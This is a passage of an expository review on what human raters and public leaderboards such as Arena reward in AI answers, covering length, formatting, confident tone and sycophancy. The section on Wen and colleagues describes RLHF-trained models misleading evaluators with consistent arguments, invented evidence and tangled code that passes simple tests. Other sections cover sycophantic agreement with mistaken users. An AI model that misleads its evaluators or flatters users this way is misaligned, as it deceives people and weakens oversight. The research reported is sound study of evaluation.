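The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the error marks. An error type's weight is how many points the predicted score falls when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also lowered the predicted score, but by much less. Four types had no weight, though they were also the rarest, each appearing in fewer than 1% of texts.

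The low weight on factual errors doesn't show that scorers were indifferent to facts, because they may have missed many of the errors. Refusals are obvious, but checking a fact may take a web search. Annotators agreed more about refusals (0.94 on a chance-corrected scale) than about factual errors (0.64). If many scorers missed the factual errors, the weight would be low even if those who noticed them took off several points. Scores given after an error check tracked errors more closely, which suggests that missed errors were part of the explanation.

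General impressions also seem to have affected the error marks. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch makes the response irrelevant but doesn't make it less true. Annotators correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that people form an early opinion of a response, which then affects their answers to narrower questions.

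### Confident and cautious wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models one of four hidden instructions about tone: respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively"; be cautious and uncertain, as if they did not know the topic; use simple language; or use complex language. Including a baseline with no added instruction, the models produced 1,500 texts. Separate groups of crowd workers gave overall scores, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex the texts were.

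The instructions could change the true number of errors as well as the tone, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Leaving out refusals, they compared their own labels with the crowd workers':

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, according to crowd workers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
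| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers thought that the assertive texts had the fewest factual errors and the cautious texts the most, the reverse of the order in the researchers' labels. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The workers' answers are the clearest evidence that raters misjudge accuracy from tone, because they were responding to a direct question about factual errors and had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Complex language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors they reported.

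The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The researchers' percentages correspond to about 12 errors in 59 baseline texts, 6 in 48 cautious texts and 14 in 57 assertive texts. On those counts, the shortfall in reported errors is a little over two standard errors larger for assertive texts than for cautious ones, but the difference between assertive and baseline texts could easily be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

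The crowd figures may overstate how many errors each worker missed. In the first experiment, the researchers combined four workers' marks by majority and counted an even split as half an error. They describe the second experiment's setup as similar. If each worker independently spotted 30% of errors, this rule would count only about 22% of them.

Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity). Hosking and colleagues warn that people may score a text higher because it sounds confident, or may hear confidence in a text they already think is good. The hidden instructions should help separate these explanations, because the researchers chose the tone. Assertive texts scored slightly higher than the baseline, and cautious ones scored lowest. However, the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and scorers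 disliked refusals most.

### Planted errors

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with several minor ones, with several major ones, with the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English, and with the grammar of an intermediate learner. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers then checked the answers by hand and corrected those that didn't fit the description.

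Crowd workers compared every pair of versions in both orders, 5,280 comparisons in all, and could declare a tie. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo points:

| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
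| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Among crowd workers, every long version outscored every short one. A long answer with several major errors scored 55 Elo points higher than a short correct answer, which implies a win rate of about 58%. It also scored 10 points higher than a long, accurate answer with bad grammar, but that implies a win rate of only 51.4%. Experts scored the short correct answer 137 points higher than the long one with major errors, an implied win rate of about 69%. The experts' scores may understate their preferences, because Wu and Aji used the vote-by-vote Elo procedure, which starts every version at 1,000, and each version had only about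 33 expert comparisons to move it from there.

The crowd workers' main problem seems to have been overlooking or misjudging errors rather than giving them too little weight. When Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, crowd workers gave the short correct answers 963 points for accuracy and the short answers with major errors 955. Experts distinguished accurate from inaccurate answers much better, and their accuracy scores closely matched their overall scores, which suggests that people who recognise errors do penalise them.

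GPT-4 showed the opposite failure as a judge. In its written explanations, it sometimes identified the factual errors in a long answer, but it still rated that answer above a short correct one.

It is hard to know how closely the crowd workers read. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing. A worker who finds this answer as accurate as ordinary advice about sleep and exercise may not be reading, even though the website made each worker wait 20 seconds before submitting. The answers also differed in more than their errors, because GPT-4 wrote a new text for each kind of answer. A worker might prefer one correct answer to another only because its advice is better.

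Raters had better results in the 2025 planted-error test, which inserted wrong names, numbers and dates into existing answers. If each tie counts as half a win, its annotators preferred the unaltered answer about 72% of the time. The scores from Wu and Aji's crowd workers imply that they preferred correct answers to those with several minor errors about 58% of the time. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but Wu and Aji's 2023 result is clearly not a limit on what paid raters can do.

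The error rates in both 2023 studies describe models that developers have since replaced, and Wu and Aji instructed GPT-4 to write the errors they tested. Current models make fewer crude mistakes, and the remaining ones may well be harder to spot. People may still rely on what they can see when checking takes effort.

### Padding, jargon, lists and flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues used their paired rewrites to test five attributes one at a time. For each attribute, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The researchers compared these preferences with the choices of four reward models and three general language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

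In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. Wu and Aji's study changed something different, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Their longer answers had room for more advice, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues told the model to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which tends to produce padding. People may like longer answers for the extra content they usually contain rather than for their length.

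Responses rewritten to include jargon did even worse, with people choosing them 20.9% of the time and reward models 47.5%. The rewriting instruction asked for terminology suited to technical readers, but the raters were members of the public, so specialists might have chosen differently.

People and reward models each favored the more structured version, typically a list, in roughly 90% of pairs. However, the appendix gives the wrong instruction for the step that should have removed the structure. The model is told to remove agreeable language, in the same words used for the sycophancy test. This is probably a copying mistake in the paper, but if the researchers did use that instruction, the two versions may not have differed mainly in layout.

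Vagueness was the only attribute the researchers judged themselves, because most of the questions were about research on language processing. They mostly preferred specific answers, and the reward models' rankings differed from theirs in more than half of the pairs. But the three researchers had already defined vagueness as a flaw, so they were perhaps unlikely to prefer vague answers.

The result for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, is the most surprising. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. About 85 pairs had a clear majority, so the margin of error for the human figure is roughly 11 percentage points either way. This rules out both a preference among these raters as strong as the automated judges' and any simple claim that people always reward flattery.

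The agreement figures imply that the three raters were unanimous on about 22% of the pairs that had a majority, close to the 25% expected by chance. They don't show whether the raters were indifferent or had opposite tastes.

The flattery was also mild. The rewriting instruction was to validate the user's view and mirror their language, but not to be "over the top". The questions expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The raters had not written the questions, so the compliments were for someone else. Someone who holds the opinion might enjoy the agreeable version more.

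### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Agreement matters more when the user is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first analyzed 15,000 existing human preference comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature changed the chance that people preferred a response, holding the others constant.

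Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effects were small. Each feature changed a response's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, enough to raise an even chance to about 56%, a gap of about 42 Elo points. Truthful responses were also more likely to win in the same data. Holding 22 features constant in a regression gives weaker evidence than changing one in an experiment, because GPT-4 may have labelled some features badly and the list may have left others out.

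Sharma and colleagues also asked crowd workers to choose between two responses to each of 266 common misconceptions, one that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

This experiment measured resistance to persuasive falsehoods more than a taste for flattery. The raters hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeable responses didn't flatter them. A rater who shared a misconception would choose the response that agreed with it because it seemed true. The researchers also made the falsehoods unusually convincing by generating 4,096 candidate responses for each misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, so ordinary sycophantic responses would probably have done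 worse.

In similar pairs, the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeable response above a bare correction for 95% of misconceptions. Adding an explanation to the correction usually reversed the ranking, although for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response still scored higher 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues did not report human votes on the bare corrections, so we can't say whether people would reject them as often.

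In a newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. They applied this to three sets of human preferences: Anthropic's dataset, Arena votes, and Community Alignment, which contains the choices of annotators in five countries.

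| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When two responses differed in how much they agreed with the user, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was reasonable. On Arena, for example, agreement had a 14.2-percentage-point advantage when the user made a valid factual claim. But the advantage was larger, at 23.4 points, when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, agreement had a 2.3-point disadvantage for the same kind of claim.

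These results are correlations, and on Arena the more agreeable response may also be better written or more detailed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because they put raters in different roles. An Arena visitor may choose the response she likes, while an annotator in a study about values may think more about what a model should tell people. If so, there may be no single human preference for agreement to measure.

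### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

If raters trust well-presented errors, training on their ratings could produce more such errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could count how often people approved wrong ones.

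For the reading task, they trained one version with a reward model that imitated human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. A pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they approved a wrong output, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

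| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The evaluators' extra errors did not come from less effort, because readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Evaluators were judging only correctness, so giving correctness too little weight can't explain the result. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One reader cited invented economic statistics as the reason for agreeing with the model. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read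 code that still passed the evaluators' simple tests.

However, in the later paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers in general, but argue that these experiments don't show it happening under ordinary training.

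Unless the bugs also affected what evaluators saw, the evaluators approved one set of wrong answers much more often than another set of wrong answers to the same questions. This is still evidence that presentation can hide errors from people trying to find them. It is weak evidence that standard training on preference ratings teaches a model to present errors that way.

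## What votes on public platforms reward

Public platforms collect votes from people who usually ask their own questions, whereas in experiments researchers choose the questions, recruit the raters and control what they see. Arena, one such platform, had counted more than 82 million votes by June 2026. The two responses in a vote usually differ in several ways, so Arena uses a statistical method called style control to separate the effects of length and layout from those of other differences.

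### How style adjustment works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method in August 2024. For each vote, the analyst counts four things in both responses: tokens (the word fragments that models process), headings, bold passages and lists. Each pair of counts becomes a relative difference. For length, this is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

If response A to the baker has 300 tokens and response B has 30, the result is 270/330, or 0.82. Dividing by the total makes the gap between 20 and 40 tokens count for much more (0.33) than the gap between 500 and 520 (0.02). LMSYS then rescales the differences so it can compare the effects of the four attributes.

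The Bradley-Terry formula gains one extra term for each attribute:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here a and b are the models' scores, each z is a rescaled difference, and each γ is a coefficient shared by all models. A computer finds the scores and coefficients that together make the recorded votes most probable. When two responses match in all four respects, every z is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. The gap between two adjusted scores therefore estimates how often voters would choose one model over the other if both models' responses had the same length and formatting.

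Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and its responses are always one unit longer on the rescaled measure. These votes alone can't show whether A wins because of its length. Votes on other pairs can, because most models write more than their opponents on some prompts and less on others. If those votes give length a coefficient of 0.25, the analyst subtracts 0.25 from A's unadjusted log-odds lead of 0.405. The lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 27, which implies that A would win 53.9% of votes against equally long responses.

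### The results in 2024

LMSYS fitted the formula with all four attributes, with formatting alone and with length alone. The coefficients were:

| Attribute | All four | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If the units are standard deviations, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 56% of votes. That is a gain of 43 Elo points, compared with about 5 for the same increase in lists. Arena's leaderboard was so crowded in May 2026 that 43 points could move a model past dozens of rivals.

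Some models moved a long way when LMSYS adjusted the scores:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

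Five of these models had shared sixth place, and adjustment spread them between fourth and eighteenth. The two "mini" models, smaller and cheaper versions of their developers' main models, fell furthest. In LMSYS's own table, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS wrote that it rose substantially. Developers have long since replaced these models, but the changes in rank still show how much a ranking can depend on whether the analyst makes such an adjustment.

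### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji count and tone to the factors the ranking adjusts for. A Gemini model labeled the tone of each response on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally, rose.

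Very positive responses beat neutral ones in 63.7% of votes, equivalent to a lead of 98 Elo points. Much of this advantage probably came from other qualities of the responses, because the coefficients for tone were small in the regression, which accounts for response length and which model wrote each response. They were 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji had a coefficient of −0.004, so voters did not seem to reward them once tone, length and formatting were equal.

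Responses with a very negative tone won 54% of votes against neutral ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened when visitors asked for that tone, with prompts such as "Roast me". If so, tone can be part of answering a request correctly, and an adjustment that treats it only as style will misjudge the model.

### What the default ranking adjusts for now

LMArena's public ranking of text models still appears to adjust for style by default. The clearest sign in its changelog is an exception from August 2025, when LMArena switched its leaderboard for models with web search to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula because style had different effects there. The changelog, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, doesn't list the style attributes in the default formula or record the addition of tone or emoji, although Chen and colleagues had said that sentiment control would soon reach every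 category.

LMArena began turning 10% of chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these votes, people favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May 2026, LMArena added two other terms to its text, vision, search and document rankings to estimate these advantages and remove them from the scores.

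These two corrections are easier to justify than a correction for length. Appearing on the left doesn't make a response more useful, so correcting for that advantage can't remove a real quality difference from the ratings.

### What adjustment can remove

A longer response may win because it contains more useful information. If the formula has no measure of information, the length coefficient will include some of the effect of information, and adjusting for length will then penalise models for being informative. LMSYS's results show that one coefficient can include another attribute's effect. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when length was added to the formula, presumably because responses with more lists also tend to be longer.

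LMSYS acknowledged that a longer response may also be better, for example when a model works through a reasoning question step by step. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, raters mostly preferred the shorter version when the extra words added little, so Arena's positive coefficient for length may mostly reflect what the extra words contained. But the experiment's raters and prompts differed from Arena's, and some Arena voters may well be impressed by length itself.

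Adjustment can also remove too little. A confident tone, a compliment or a well-phrased opening can win votes without changing any of the four counts. Counting headings also doesn't show whether they helped, since two headings might make a long travel plan easier to use but would look out of place in a short condolence letter. Suppose headings add 0.2 to the log-odds of winning on one kind of prompt and subtract 0.2 on another equally common kind. The average coefficient would be close to zero, so the adjustment would do almost nothing even though headings influenced votes on both kinds of prompt.

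The adjusted ranking instead discourages padding. If a developer makes every answer one unit longer and voters don't care, the model's win rate stays the same but its adjusted score falls by about 43 points, because the formula subtracts the advantage that longer answers usually have. The same penalty would discourage a developer from adding a safety warning that voters overlooked.

Whether to adjust scores for style depends partly on what the reader wants to learn from the ranking. Numbered steps help someone following a recipe, and an unadjusted score gives the model credit for them, but someone who will feed the output into another program might not care about them. Arena now says that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", and that the greater worry is style that hides errors.

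A platform could learn more by randomly changing the formatting of responses before showing them to voters. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned to run such trials.

### Measuring errors directly

In July 2026, Arena added an option that combines votes with automated fact-checking. The system extracts claims it can check on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The response whose claims have the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a bigger difference counts as a stronger win. Arena then fits one score per model to both the votes and the factual comparisons. When a visitor turns the option on, the factual comparisons get 25% of the weight by default and votes get 75%.

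Arena checked over two million claims, about 1.3 million of them from some 130,000 comparisons on its text leaderboard. Those text responses averaged five claims each, and 87% of the claims were true. The average response therefore had about 0.65 false claims, so voters often had errors to find. Yet models' scores from votes had only a weak positive correlation with their scores for factual accuracy.

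Most of the models at the top of the text leaderboard lost points as Arena increased the weight on facts. Models at the top of any list tend to fall when a second, weakly related measure is added. The best runners in a school, for example, would probably fall in a combined ranking for running and spelling. The losses alone therefore don't show that winning votes makes a model less accurate. The size of each model's change is more informative. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell heavily, while OpenAI's GPT models generally rose or held steady.

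The factual score also has weaknesses. If response A gives the baker nine correct tips and the false claim about the pans, 90% of its claims are true. A response with no false claims would beat it by only a modest margin, even though the one error ruins the cake. A response that makes no checkable claims can never lose the factual comparison. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people.

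### The same traits in other datasets

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared what people reward in different collections of votes. For each pair of responses, a Gemini model chose the one that showed more of a trait, such as confidence or politeness. The researchers then measured how far these choices matched people's preferences. Their measure, which they call strength, is

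strength = κ × relevance

where κ is Cohen's kappa with chance agreement set at 50%, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotation picks out one response. A strength of 0 means that the trait doesn't help predict votes. A positive value means that people tended to prefer the response with more of the trait.

In an analysis of 10,000 English conversations that Arena collected between June and August 2024, more structured formatting had the highest strength, at 0.17, followed by length at 0.16 and factual correctness at 0.11. Giving more examples and making more confident statements each had a strength of 0.10, while admitting limitations or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05. Since κ can't be smaller than the strength, voters chose the longer response in at least 58% of the pairs where they and the Gemini model both picked one of the two responses.

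Low strength can mean that a trait is rare rather than unimportant. Refusals also had a strength of −0.05. If one response refused more than the other in only 10% of pairs, κ would be −0.5, and voters would have chosen the one that refused more a quarter of the time. Similarly, voters may care a lot about factual errors in the pairs where they can see them.

The researchers applied the same method to MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of 10,000 pairs.

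| Trait | Arena voters | MultiPref experts | MultiPref non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.16 | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured | 0.17 | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.26 to −0.27 | −0.31 to −0.32 | −0.32 |

Length predicted choices about twice as well in MultiPref as on Arena. Some of this difference may come from different prompts and models, and some from ties, since a dataset with more ties tends to have lower strength scores. The groups of judges within MultiPref are easier to compare because they all judged the same pairs. Experts rewarded length and structure less than non-experts did, and the AI judge rewarded them most. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely more on simple rules of thumb.

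Like Arena's voters, PRISM's participants preferred longer, more confident and more factually correct responses, but they preferred more polite and less casual language. PRISM's conversations were often about controversial topics, for which people may want a more careful tone. A style adjustment estimated on Arena therefore might not suit such conversations.

All these results are correlations, and a Gemini model labelled the traits. If it tended to rate confident responses as more accurate, as human raters did in the experiments on assertive wording, some of the apparent reward for correctness would be a reward for confidence.

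### Who votes, and why

The main argument for Arena is that its visitors bring their own questions, so researchers don't have to guess what people use models for, and developers can't train models on prompts that nobody has written yet. Arena also argues that good evaluation should reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion". A visitor who wants help with a difficult letter knows better than a hired rater which draft she would send.

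However, if Surge AI is right that most visitors come for free access, those visitors have little reason to read carefully. Both sides could be right about different visitors. People who write their own questions are good judges of whether an answer fits their purpose, but they often ask because they lack the knowledge they would need to spot an error.

Like Surge AI, Arena has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells evaluations to the developers it ranks and reported annualised revenue of $100 million in June 2026.

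Another platform tries to collect votes from people who haven't come to judge models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on comparisons that users make during ordinary chats. Scale AI, which also sells human-labelled data, adjusts the scores for length, formatting and loading time. Adjusting for speed raises the same difficulty as adjusting for formatting. A faster answer may win without being better written, but users do value speed, and a buyer choosing a model for live customer support would want the scores to reflect it.

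Arena's converted chats now gather similar votes, with longer and harder prompts and more coding than its usual comparisons. But a user who is interrupted and wants to return to her task may click the first response without reading both, which would produce the preference for the left-hand side that LMArena found. Adding a term to the formula removes the left side's average advantage but can't recover what those users would have chosen if they had read both responses.

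### Building a model to win votes

Once a leaderboard influences buyers, developers have a reason to find out what its voters like. Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, but a different version, labelled "Experimental", competed on Arena. Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and changed its policy.

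Findeis and colleagues gave the released version the same prompts and used an AI judge to compare the responses. The Arena version's responses were rated longer, more enthusiastic, more engaging and more heavily formatted in at least 97% of the pairs where the judge found a difference. The Arena version also followed requested output formats somewhat less strictly. People who chose Maverick because of its Arena score would have downloaded a model that wrote very differently from the one voters rated.

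Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test many private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the score of the one they released. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before launching Llama 4. By late April 2025, LMArena had run more than 300 pre-release tests.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of the paper's claims:

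- **Secret rules.** LMArena had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could submit as many versions as the platform had room for. Since January 2025 it had helped Cohere, where many of the paper's authors work, to test nine.
- **Share of open models.** The paper put open-source models at 8.8% of the leaderboard. LMArena counted 40.9%, because it included models such as Llama whose weights anyone can download.
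- **Training on Arena data.** The paper reported a gain of 112% from using such data. LMArena pointed out that this result came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, and involved no human votes.
- **Gains from private testing.** The paper suggested that testing many versions could raise a score by more than 100 points. LMArena replied that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect disappears as new votes arrive.

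LMArena's figure is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. If 50 equally good versions each received 3,000 votes, each score would have a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score would be about 14 points too high on average, an error that new votes would correct.

But versions of a model can also differ in how much voters like them, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit of testing, since it helps developers find their best model. Whether it does depends on what makes the versions differ. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions whose substance varies with a standard deviation of 10 Elo points and whose style varies, independently, with a standard deviation of 30. The version voters like most is expected to be about 63 points above the average version, with only about 6 of those points coming from substance. In practice, style could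 easily vary more than substance, because a developer can change a model's tone with a short instruction, but making it more accurate is harder.

In its reply on fairness, LMArena acknowledged that larger companies submit more versions because they develop more models. A rule that lets everyone test without a fixed limit therefore helps larger companies most.

### Current rules for unreleased models

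According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions under anonymous labels, as capacity allows. Arena runs each test until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws the model. It shares the results privately with the developer and removes the model from the site. It also gives the developer conversation data from the test to help improve the model.

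If the developer later releases a tested model, its score carries a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had proposed a narrower rule that covered only developers testing more than ten models in parallel. The present rule deals well with lucky scores, but it doesn't require developers to disclose how many versions they tested or how the others scored. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model was the only version tested or the most popular of 30.

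Other rules address the confusion over Llama 4. A developer that wants an early score for a model available only on Arena must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks. It must also confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

This prevents a developer from testing one model and releasing another, but a company can comply fully by giving all its users the chatty version that won the votes. For public models under test, Arena's policy of April 30, 2026 also let developers choose the system prompt, a standing instruction that can set a model's tone. An apparently more recent version of the policy no longer contains the sentence allowing this.

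### Predicting votes without voters

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's score before people have voted on it. A reward model trained on millions of past votes gives each response a number. To rank a new model, Arena takes prompts and responses from recent comparisons, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses the reward model to estimate which response people would choose. It combines these simulated votes with real votes for the other models and calculates scores in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour.

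Arena tested this by training the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and predicting the scores of models released later. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.98. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the higher-scoring model in a pair over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. The only evidence for these figures is Arena's account of its own product.

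A correlation this high shows that voters' average preferences follow regular patterns, so the ranking can't be mostly the result of random clicking. The reward model may still be much worse at predicting individual votes, because errors cancel out over thousands of prompts. Arena reports that the model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models, but doesn't give the accuracy itself. It also acknowledges that many votes are ambiguous because users value different qualities.

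Votes can be predictable even if voters choose responses for reasons other than quality. If every voter always chose the longer response, a program that counted words would predict the ranking perfectly. A reward model trained on votes learns to reproduce whatever influenced them, including any shared tendency to overlook errors in a polished answer. To test whether AutoEval's scores measure quality, Arena would have to compare them with something other than votes, such as whether users' code ran or their letters got a reply.

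AutoEval also makes it easier to select models for their appeal to voters. Arena recommends using it to choose the most promising candidates from a large pool before a live test. A developer could then compare hundreds of versions without waiting for visitors to vote, and the best-scoring version would match voters' tastes even more closely.

Training on votes can work too, at least for images. In October 2026, Arena reported that FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator, had reached second place on the live image leaderboard after Arena trained it on five million votes combined with scores from explicit criteria. Because training used both, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the votes.

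## What users say they value and what they reward

PRISM, unlike Arena, links people's ratings to priorities they stated beforehand. Chen and colleagues compared these ratings and priorities for 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper from October 2026.

Participants had rated the importance of each attribute on a slider from 0 to 100. The average was 89.6 for helpful and relevant responses, 88.7 for factual and informative ones, 86.8 for well-written ones, 80.5 for safety, 76.0 for summarising several viewpoints, 69.8 for creativity, and 54.2 for reflecting the participant's own values. Participants didn't have to trade one attribute against another, so they could rate almost everything as important. Chen and colleagues therefore mainly used relative priorities. They subtracted each person's average from each of their seven scores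 and divided the results by the spread of those scores.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Someone who asks hard questions may get longer answers and also be harder to please. To keep such differences out of the results, Chen and colleagues compared only answers that one participant had scored for one prompt. Suppose the baker gives 80 to an answer of 60 words and 50 to an answer of 40 words. The analysis uses the 30-point gap and the 20-word difference, so her generosity and the difficulty of her question cancel out. The regression also controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

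Simple programs measured twelve features of each answer. Seven were supposed to match attributes in the survey. For factual content, for example, the program counted numbers and capitalised words, so an answer with the wrong pan sizes would score as well as one with the right sizes. The survey had not asked about the other five. The table shows how many rating points were associated with an increase of one standard deviation in some of these features.

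| Feature | Did the survey ask about it? | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes | +3.69 |
| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Phrases urging caution | Yes | +0.05 |

A participant's scores in one conversation typically spanned 52 points, and an answer one standard deviation longer scored higher by about a tenth of that range. Which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. Most of the variation must have come from something else, such as what the answers said or inconsistency among PRISM's raters.

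These are associations, and as on Arena, people may have liked longer answers for their extra content rather than their length. Later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a score only 1.84 points higher.

### Cues and qualities

Chen and colleagues interpret these results using the lens model, which they trace to a 1955 paper by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. According to this model, people can't observe a quality such as accuracy directly, so they infer it from cues they can see. The baker sees headings, detail and a confident tone, and concludes that the writer knows about pans. How well she judges accuracy depends on how much she relies on each cue and how well that cue predicts accuracy. She may want an accurate answer and still choose the wrong one because she relied on a poor cue.

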